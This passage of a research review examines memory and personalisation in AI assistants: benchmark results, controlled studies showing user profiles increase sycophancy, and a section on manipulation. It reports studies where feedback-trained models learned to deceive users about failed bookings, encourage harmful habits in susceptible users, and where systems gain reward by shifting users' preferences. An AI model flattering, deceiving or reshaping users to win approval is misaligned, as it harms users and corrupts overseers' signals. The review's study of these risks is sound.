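| Full history in the prompt | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
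| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| A-MEM | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PRefine | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

A-MEM's linked notes help a lot when the answer is somewhere in the history, but do slightly worse than the full history when it isn't. PRefine is the only method in the table that improves on the full history in all three cases, though it scores only 32.3 in the hardest case.

Most of PRefine's improvement comes from its checker. In a comparison over three of the models, models given the full history scored 29.7 on these requests. PRefine scored 21.5 without the checker, 13.4 when it revised its description five times without checking, and 57.9 with the checker. A similar check added little in PROSE, possibly because a writing sample shows a style directly, whereas a single restaurant booking fits many explanations, so a first guess about it is more likely to be wrong.

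MPT also suits a method like this unusually well. It covers only five kinds of preference, such as low cost or saving energy, and each request depends on just one. The researchers assembled many of the users from separate conversations in a dataset that doesn't identify speakers. They ensured that actions supporting a preference always outnumber those against it, so the users are easier to summarise than someone who flies economy but insists on good restaurants. The researchers also tested two models on requests with no details, using seven functions that had played no part in building the memories. PRefine's lead over LangMem, which keeps a structured profile of the user, was less than three points in both.

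PERMA tests assistants on requests that depend on several preferences at once, such as a trip that involves flights, a hotel and restaurants. A simulated user gives feedback on the assistant's answers until the assistant completes the task and satisfies all the user's preferences. With simple retrieval by similarity, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on the first attempt in 46.1% of tasks from one domain, but in only 20.4% of those that spanned several. MemOS, the best memory system on the single-domain tasks, fell from 54.8% to 30.6%.

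The multiple-choice scores hardly showed the problem. Simple retrieval's score dropped only from 70.2% to 68.2%, even though its success at writing answers more than halved. Liu and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice accuracy alone can't show how well a memory works on such tasks. Some of the fall in first-attempt success must come from the tasks themselves, since an answer that has to satisfy more preferences can fail in more ways. But users face the same difficulty, and they receive written answers instead of a list of options.

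### Histories that the assistant helps to create

In all the benchmarks described so far, the histories existed before the tested assistant saw them. In normal use, an assistant's own actions affect what it can learn about the user. If it always asks before sending a message, it may never find out that the user would have been happy for it to go ahead. An angry reply to a message it sent too soon would give it useful evidence about when to ask.

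Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built MemPABench to include this effect. The assistant works for each of four simulated users over 99 sessions representing four months. It has to learn 14 preferences about how to work with the user, such as how much to explain and when to act without asking. Each preference has separate settings for work and private life, for a total of 28 per user. The simulated users never name a setting and only react to what the assistant does. Five scripted events per user, such as an assistant action that turns out badly, each change one setting.

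Assistants using Mem0, MemOS or simple retrieval were no better at choosing the right settings than an assistant without memory. An assistant with file-based memory chose more accurately, but it applied preferences in the wrong contexts. For example, such an assistant might learn that a user wants work emails sent without confirmation, and then send a personal email to her mother without confirmation too. Even when the assistant had the right preference available, it often followed its default behaviour instead, much like the coding assistants in the TellOnce study.

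Because each assistant creates its own history, Li and colleagues can test the whole process of acting, getting a reaction and learning from it. However, this makes a low score harder to explain, because the memory system may have lost evidence of the user's preferences, or the assistant may have behaved in ways that produced little of it. Also testing every memory system on the same recorded history would help to separate these two causes.

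The four users are adaptations of television characters from The Big Bang Theory and The Office. The researchers changed names and places so that a model couldn't rely on training data about the shows. This appears to have worked, since a model predicted 53.2% of the settings correctly when given a character's real identity but only 46.4% when given the disguised profile, close to the 45.2% expected by chance. However, sitcom characters have unusually distinctive habits, and four of them can't represent the range of people who use assistants.

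### Testing on what real people did

*MEMORYCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses years of Amazon reviews from real customers rather than invented users. The system receives a customer's earlier reviews and has four tasks: predict how many stars she gave a product, rank products by how much they would interest her, write a title for her review, and write the review itself. The right answers are what she actually did, so the benchmark needs no model to judge the results. It scores the generated titles and reviews by counting the words they share with hers, which penalises a good paraphrase.

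With a customer's full history in the prompt, GPT-5 predicted book ratings with an average error of 0.33 stars. But a system that always predicted five stars would also do well for a customer who gives nearly everything five. Ranking was harder for GPT-5, which scored 0.15 for books and 0.44 for electronics on a scale from 0 to 1 that considers only the top choice.

PERMA, MPT and MemoryCD all include Mem0 and the full history, which allows a limited comparison of whether memory methods that do well with invented users also do well with real ones. Higher scores are better, except for errors in predicting ratings, where lower is better.

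| Test | Model | Full history | Mem0 | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERMA, picking an answer (%) | GPT-4o-mini | 78.0 | 68.6 | Full history |
| MPT, some details given | Five-model average | 58.2 | 61.1 | Mem0 |
| MPT, no details given | Five-model average | 35.3 | 31.3 | Full history |
| MemoryCD, error in book ratings | GPT-5 | 0.330 | 0.419 | Full history |
| MemoryCD, error in book ratings | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.670 | 0.491 | Mem0 |
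| MemoryCD, error in book ratings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.401 | 0.464 | Full history |
| MemoryCD, ranking books | GPT-5 | 0.146 | 0.184 | Mem0 |
| MemoryCD, ranking books | Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.109 | 0.172 | Mem0 |
| MemoryCD, ranking books | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.206 | 0.180 | Full history |

Which method works better depends on the task and the model, both in benchmarks with invented users and in those with real ones. Since the order isn't stable within either kind of benchmark, we can't tell whether the same method works better in both. The histories also differ in length, from about 34,000 tokens per user in PERMA to as many as 400,000 in MemoryCD, and condensing a history should help more when it is long. A fair comparison would run the same methods and models on invented and real histories of similar length.

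GPT-5's results suggest one reason why the order changes. Mem0 made the model worse at predicting ratings but better at ranking books. A condensed memory may record that a reader loves crime novels but lose how generously she rates them, and only the first matters for ranking. A developer who chose a memory system based on one of these scores could easily choose the wrong one for a different task.

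Records of real behaviour also need to be relevant to what the assistant will be used for. A customer may give a good book one star because it arrived damaged, and her review is written for strangers, so it shows little about how she likes her emails written. MemoryCD includes only people who have reviewed a minimum number of products, from 50 to 1,000 depending on the category, and they may be unlike most customers. The invented users in PersonaMem-v2 do ask an assistant for help, but nobody knows whether real people would give the same hints about their preferences.

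## Controlled tests of how memory can worsen answers

Most personalisation benchmarks reward an assistant for using what it knows about a user, so they can't detect answers that would have been better without that knowledge. A controlled test can detect them by asking the same question with and without the user's profile or history. If the model approves of a bad plan in 30% of answers without the profile and 50% with it, the profile accounts for the extra 20 percentage points, because nothing else changed.

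Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a comparison of answers with and without memory needs many questions or repeated attempts. It also needs a standard for what counts as worse that doesn't depend on whether the user likes the answer. Even if the answers with memory are worse by that standard, the cause may be the facts about the user, an instruction that came with them, or just the longer prompt.

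### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison with real people's chat histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 requests and about 34,000 tokens.

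The study distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is approving of the user or flattering her, such as by assuring her that she behaved well in a quarrel. Perspective sycophancy is presenting a subject from her point of view, such as by explaining a tax policy the way her party would, even without telling her she is right.

To test agreement, the researchers took ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the stories so that any student could plausibly have told them, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o then judged the answers, counting one as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. In a sample of 300 answers, its verdict matched that of the majority of three human judges 81.5%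 of the time.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with the student's real conversations, and with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from those conversations. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context (%) | Change with real conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
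| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | Not significant |

The models were already sycophantic without context, perhaps partly because developers train them on people's approval. The changes come from a regression that also controls for the students' gender and politics, so adding them to the first column only roughly estimates the final rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this estimate is about three quarters of the answers.

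The profile condenses the conversation, yet it had a much larger effect on three of the five models. This may be because a profile puts the user's traits together where the model can't overlook them. It may also be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user.

They also gave the models conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. These unrelated conversations raised agreement sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so much of the effect of real conversations on these two models may have nothing to do with the user. The Llama result is less reliable than the others because the model often responded to long contexts with gibberish, and the researchers excluded 38% of its real conversations and 55% of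 its unrelated ones.

GPT 5.1 was an exception. Neither the conversations nor the profiles significantly changed its agreement, so a model can receive a user's history without becoming more flattering. The study can't show why GPT 5.1 differed.

In the test of perspective sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained a possible government policy on ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversations. The students saw both explanations in random order and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own political views. On average, the conversations made no significant difference, but the ratings rose by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points when the model could correctly infer the student's politics.

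The students found GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%. They had mostly asked for help with coursework and everyday tasks, which reveal little about politics. A history longer than two weeks would presumably reveal more and allow more mirroring. Whether the mirroring is excessive is partly a matter of judgement, because a request for one possible policy has no single right answer.

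### Personal details where they don't belong

Flattery is only one way to misuse a memory. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, divide over-personalisation into three types:

- **Irrelevance** is bringing the user's life into an answer that doesn't call for it. Some of the test questions are bait, which looks related to her interests but isn't about them.
- **Sycophancy** includes accepting a false statement, taking the user's side in any moral dispute, and confirming a memory that the assistant doesn't have.
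- **Repetition** is giving similar answers to different questions because they all lead back to the same few facts about the user. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between the answers.

The benchmark has 1,700 questions for 20 users. The table shows overall scores from 0 to 100, where higher means less over-personalisation.

| Model | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
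|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 52.1 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.9 | 47.7 | 38.3 | 35.0 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

Adding memory lowered the score by 26% to 61% across six models. Part of this drop is inevitable, because a model without memory can't bring up details of the user's life, so it scores close to 100 on irrelevance. The sycophancy questions make a fairer comparison, since a model can accept a false statement with or without memory. On those questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 81.0 to 44.4 with Mem0, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 92.4 to 53.6.

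Better recall didn't prevent over-personalisation. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS answered 78% of questions correctly on a separate recall test, compared with 49% for simple retrieval, but it over-personalised more. Memory can apparently distort answers even when it recalls too little to help. Mem0 answered only 6% of the recall questions correctly, though the setup may be partly responsible for such a low figure, and it still lowered the score for avoiding over-personalisation by 44%.

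Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems returned notes even when a question had nothing to do with the user. The models then put more than twice as much weight, called attention, on each token of those notes as on each token of the question. The higher attention doesn't prove that a note changed the answer, but it fits the results.

### Memories chosen to cause trouble

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether models ignore memories when they should and whether they use them when needed, because an assistant that ignored all its memories would avoid over-personalisation but be of little use. In 200 cases, the model should ignore memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, it should answer a neutral question objectively even though the memories contain the user's beliefs or self-image. In the last 100, it needs the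 memories to answer well. The table shows failure rates (%) for eight of the 18 models.

| Model | Uses an unrelated memory | Sycophancy | Neglects a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5 | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
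| Grok 4 | 86.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 91.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 rarely used unrelated memories, but they also failed to use useful ones more than half the time, so memory of any kind may have had little effect on their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well at both ignoring unrelated memories and using useful ones. No model did well on sycophancy, though newer ones may do better.

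These rates are a poor guide to how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for memories that were likely to make a model fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a set of memories and a request, three models answered, and another model scored how badly the memories distorted the answers. The search then produced variations on the most damaging cases. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that the sycophancy cases still approximate the risk in real use, but they found those cases with the same search.

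The scoring is also strict. For the first two kinds of case, each model answered every request three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the case. The median model's 53% failure rate for unrelated memories therefore means that between 22% and 53% of its individual answers were bad. The rate would be 22% if each attempt failed independently, and 53% if the same cases failed on every attempt.

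The benchmark shows that the memories cause many of the failures. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, inappropriate use of unrelated memories became 2 to 12 times less common. Removing the memories also greatly reduced sycophancy.

### Knowing this user or having any profile

A model might flatter a user because of particular facts in her profile, or because including any profile in the prompt makes flattery more likely. A developer can withhold particular facts, but that won't help if any profile has this effect.

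*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* separates the effects of user profiles and retrieved conversations by testing 13 models with neither, either or both. On a five-point scale of resistance to sycophancy, a profile lowered scores by 2.08 points and retrieved conversations lowered them by 0.56. Scores for avoiding irrelevant personal details fell by 2.05 points with a profile and 0.01 with retrieved conversations. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained gross domestic product to a retired police officer, then compared it to crime statistics because of his former job.

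The researchers then took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tested each under 20 personalisation conditions. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy. Only 5.5% were specific to particular profiles, meaning that a quarter of the profiles or fewer produced it.

Another of the study's experiments contradicts that conclusion. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. In one example, a user who favours pragmatism and dislikes German idealism asks about Hegel, and GPT-5.4 answers that Hegel often seems to turn "insight into fog". An admirer of idealism would presumably have received a kinder assessment. The two results are compatible if most profiles lead the model to take a side and the stated preference determines which one. The 5.5% figure also can't show that a profile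 is necessary, since the researchers chose questions that had already produced sycophancy, and some might do so without a profile.

A more direct test is to give the model a mismatched profile, which belongs to somebody else. This is the same kind of text as the user's own profile but has no information about the user. If adding any profile at all makes a model more agreeable, a mismatched one should have as much effect as the user's own.

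*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used this control with 14 models. The researchers generated 3,298 messages, each designed to draw undeserved agreement from a model talking to a particular invented user. The stranger was as unlike that user as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The researchers counted agreement as sycophantic only when a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

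| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| A stranger's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| The user's own conversations | +1.7 |
| A stranger's conversations | +2.2 |
| Questions and answers on mathematics, science and coding | −1.45 |

Nearly all of a profile's effect depends on whether it is the user's own. The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

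Conversations, however, raised inappropriate agreement slightly more when they were a stranger's than when they were the user's own, so the effect didn't depend on the model knowing the user. Personal conversation in general seems to make models more agreeable, perhaps because of its tone. Length alone can't explain this, because equally long technical material reduced inappropriate agreement.

One weakness of this control is that the researchers wrote each message for a particular user, so that user's own profile is more likely than a stranger's to be relevant. If a nurse makes a false claim about a drug, for example, her profile gives the model a reason to defer to her, but a farmer's profile doesn't. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of having a relevant profile. Another nurse's profile would make a better control. If it had the same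 effect as the user's own, that would suggest that relevance matters more than identity, and would help explain why so many profiles produced sycophancy in the study with 13 models.

The effect of about 7 points is also much smaller than the 45 points that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the questions, the measures and the instructions that came with the profiles all differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think their own figure probably overstates the effect in real use, because invented users express their preferences more clearly than real ones. They also found that the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points after a long technical conversation and to 1.8 after a long conversation with the same user, so profiles may do the most harm at the start of a new chat.

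### What filters, instructions and training achieve

Pulipaka and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to show the model only relevant memories, by admitting only those whose similarity to the request exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% reduced the misuse of unrelated memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the filter also removed almost all the helpful memories, so failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

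A language model did better at selecting memories, cutting the misuse of unrelated ones from 50% to 31% while neglect of useful ones rose only from 19% to 27%. But sycophancy hardly changed, probably because a user's belief about a subject is relevant to a question about it, so even a perfect relevance filter would let it through. Hu and colleagues also tested filtering and compressing memories, but this brought limited improvement and often reduced useful personalisation.

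Developers can leave the memories in the prompt and instruct the model on how to use them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling the model to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced failures but also suppressed useful personalisation. A prompt refined by automatic search offered a better compromise. It included instructions to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as facts. However, the search used examples from the same benchmark, so the prompt may work less well elsewhere.

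*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization* tested another instruction, which makes the model first consider whether it needs the user's information to answer. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less distortion.

| Model and problem | No user information | Profile and memory | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, irrelevant details | 100 | 15.6 | 91.0 |
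| Gemini 2.5 Pro, irrelevant details | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sycophancy | 99.5 | 20.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sycophancy | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, useful options included | 86.5 | 39.1 | 45.4 |

The instruction removed most of the irrelevant remarks but much less of the sycophancy. A model can still slant its answer towards a user's opinions after it stops mentioning them.

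The last row concerns narrowing, where personalised advice leaves out options that would have been useful to the user. When asked about earning extra money, models steered people aged 22 or under towards work such as online surveys, and women towards selling crafts. Users see only the suggestions they get, so they cannot tell what is missing.

Training is the least tested remedy. Pulipaka and colleagues propose penalising inappropriate use of memory during training but didn't test it. Profiles had small effects on GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, which suggests that a model can learn to resist them, but the experiments can't show whether this kind of training was responsible.

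Users' ratings may not be a good measure of whether a remedy works. In the study of 13 models, adding a profile reduced the average score for resisting sycophancy from 86.9 to 30.9 out of 100, while annotators' ratings of usefulness rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5.

### Adapting the form but not the conclusion

These results don't show that an assistant should forget that a user likes bullet points, because it can adapt the form and detail of an answer without changing the conclusions. For example, it can explain a drug's side effects in three lines to one person and in two pages to another, and give both the same estimate of the risk.

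Some conclusions should depend on the user. If she is allergic to the drug, the assistant should recommend a different one. Her allergy is a fact that changes what is good for her, but her belief that the drug is harmless doesn't change the risk. The refined prompt in PersistBench makes this distinction by warning against treating beliefs as facts, and the paper's results give some support to the idea that a model can follow that warning without ignoring useful memories.

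However, the form of an answer can affect the user's conclusions. A three-line answer may leave out a rare side effect that would have changed the user's mind. The same can happen when an assistant stops writing caveats because the user always deletes them.

None of these experiments tested memories of style alone. The profiles in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization*, for example, combine preferences with the user's job, health and emotional state. Researchers could give a model only style notes, such as "short emails, no formal closing", and repeat the ten questions about personal conflicts. If the model approved of the user's behaviour no more often than it did without the notes, developers could safely apply such notes to every answer and use the user's opinions only when a request calls for them.

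## Evidence that assistants could manipulate the users they model

In the controlled tests, adding a profile to the prompt produced flattery as a side effect. Manipulation, which would be more serious, here means influencing what people believe, want or do by getting around their judgement, for instance by deceiving them, hiding facts that matter to them or exploiting a weakness. An assistant that calls a user's report brilliant because praise earns good ratings is manipulating her, even if nobody intended it to, whereas giving her good reasons to keep the report's caveats is persuasion. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes manipulative outputs that include ones that distort beliefs, prolong use or steer decisions.

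An assistant with a user model could end up manipulating the user in three ways:

- Training rewards the assistant for users' approval, and it learns to win that approval by bad means.
- The assistant changes what the user wants, so that she becomes easier to satisfy.
- Somebody else, such as an advertiser or a political campaign, uses the user model to persuade her.

### Learning to win approval by bad means

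In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the updated model talked to more simulated users.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
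| A booking fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had safety training and rarely behaved this way, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

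At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. This is unrealistic for conversations that resemble therapy, so the researchers reduced the share of those who did to 2% in these conversations. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up only to sensible advice, and the other 2%, who are susceptible, give one only to harmful encouragement. An assistant that gives everyone sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, one that encourages everyone gets it from 2%, and one that fits its answer to the user gets it from all of them. Fitting the answer to the user gains only two percentage points over giving everyone sensible advice, but no rating counts against it.

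The model can target susceptible users only if it can tell them apart from other users. In the experiment, it received background information hinting that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It also learned to target them when the information didn't describe them as gullible. A user model built from past conversations could supply similar clues. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about them.

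Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often worked better, but it backfired in the booking task. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, so a developer who relied on them would probably have released the model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The added safety examples improved some scores without making the model much safer in the therapy conversations.

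These experiments show what training can produce if some people reward harmful answers. The researchers chose the share of susceptible users and designed their reactions, so the results don't measure how many real people would reward such answers. The closest evidence from real people that Williams and colleagues cite is a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about facts and code.

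*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance depended on how a message was framed, with appeals to authority and emotion having the strongest effects, and concluded that vulnerability to manipulation isn't necessarily a fixed trait. If so, a stored label such as "gullible" would be of limited use to a manipulative assistant, though the assistant could still respond to signs of weakness in the current conversation.

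### The ChatGPT update that testers liked

OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

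The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company believed the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

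OpenAI was less certain about memory's effect on sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The later controlled tests found this effect in several models, but not all.

OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

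This case shows that approval from real users can mislead a developer about a real product. OpenAI made several changes at once, so the case doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings caused. The model in the simulation targeted susceptible users, but OpenAI didn't report that its model did.

### When changing the user scores higher than serving her

An assistant can also earn approval by changing the person who gives it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of sequential decisions, an action a takes the world from state s to state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her judgement. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the system's actions can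 change θ as well as s.

In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. How he values each action depends on which state he is in.

| Bob's state | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

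Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of Bob's rewards, valuing each action according to his state at that moment. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he dislikes only the first exposure. The system therefore earns more by changing Bob than by respecting what he wanted at the start.

Over H steps, influencing Bob gives a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1) and leaving him alone gives 10H, so influence gives more reward from the third step onwards. If Bob's first reaction were −1,000 instead, influence would still give more from the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two cognitive states and a permanent change. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, influence gives the most total reward over a long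 enough period.

Gao and colleagues try to minimise the total edit cost, which has the same structure because each edit reflects what the user wants at that moment. An assistant could reduce the total by learning the user's style or by getting the user used to its own.

Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, because exposing him would earn −100 and leaving him alone would earn 10. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click before it loses the user's trust, so a system has to look further ahead to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning period removes every incentive to influence users.

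### Eight standards for judging a changed preference

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight standards for deciding which version of a person should judge the system's actions. In the table, they apply each standard to Bob in his natural state.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Choice for Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence him | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
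| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | It ignores earlier objections, so influence can win even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | It can lock in preferences that she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Leave him alone | It gives up on improving her natural development, and can still lead to bad influence |
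| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Leave him alone | It may rule out nearly all useful actions |
| Myopic reward | The person now, considering only the next step | Leave him alone | It misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person chosen as correct | Depends on the version chosen | Somebody has to choose the version |
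| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | Leave him alone | One version's objection can block all help |

Judging by a person's initial wishes can also lead the system to change that person. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system following his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he hates it once he becomes a poet.

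The two most cautious standards, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous benefit, avoid harm in both cases, but they may also prevent influence that people would welcome. For example, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has more energy she wants the nudges. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Her rewards are exactly the same as his, though, so no rule based only on those numbers can do both, and someone has to decide which version of each person's preferences to trust.

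A defender of real-time reward might want to value Bob's first objection below −100 to reflect its importance, but this wouldn't settle the conflict. The believer could raise his own numbers in response, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such conflicts.

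The argument proves that the incentive can exist, but not that assistants act on it. Williams and colleagues trained their model over as many as ten steps, and the harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so a better method might give a different result.

There is some evidence that using an assistant changes people's attitudes. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a survey in another, and neither in the third. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and came to find it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI.

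Memory didn't significantly strengthen either change. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much people's attitudes would have changed anyway. The developers also hadn't trained these chatbots to change anyone's preferences.

### When somebody else uses the information to persuade

An assistant could learn manipulation by accident, but a company or campaign with access to a user model could also deliberately instruct a language model to persuade the user and supply what it knows about her. Experiments have consistently found that language models can change people's minds, but results differ on how much more persuasive personal information makes them.

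*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises some of the most favourable evidence, four studies by Matz and colleagues with a total of 1,788 participants. Messages that ChatGPT tailored to their recipients were significantly more influential than generic ones on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes a similar result for political advertisements matched to people's personalities, but the effects on individuals were small.

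In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Gizmodo reported that some opponents received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is equivalent to an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

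These figures compare personalised GPT-4 with humans who had no personal information, so they include any advantage GPT-4 has without personalisation. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4's advantage without personal information was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). This suggests that the information helped but doesn't prove it, because two effects can be the same size even when only one result is statistically significant.

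A much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, measured the effect of personalisation directly. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to language models about political issues. The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it in the prompt.
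- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts about the participant.
- They trained a reward model to use all this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Without personalisation, a conversation moved people's opinions by an average of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), an increase of about 5%, and no personalisation method added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

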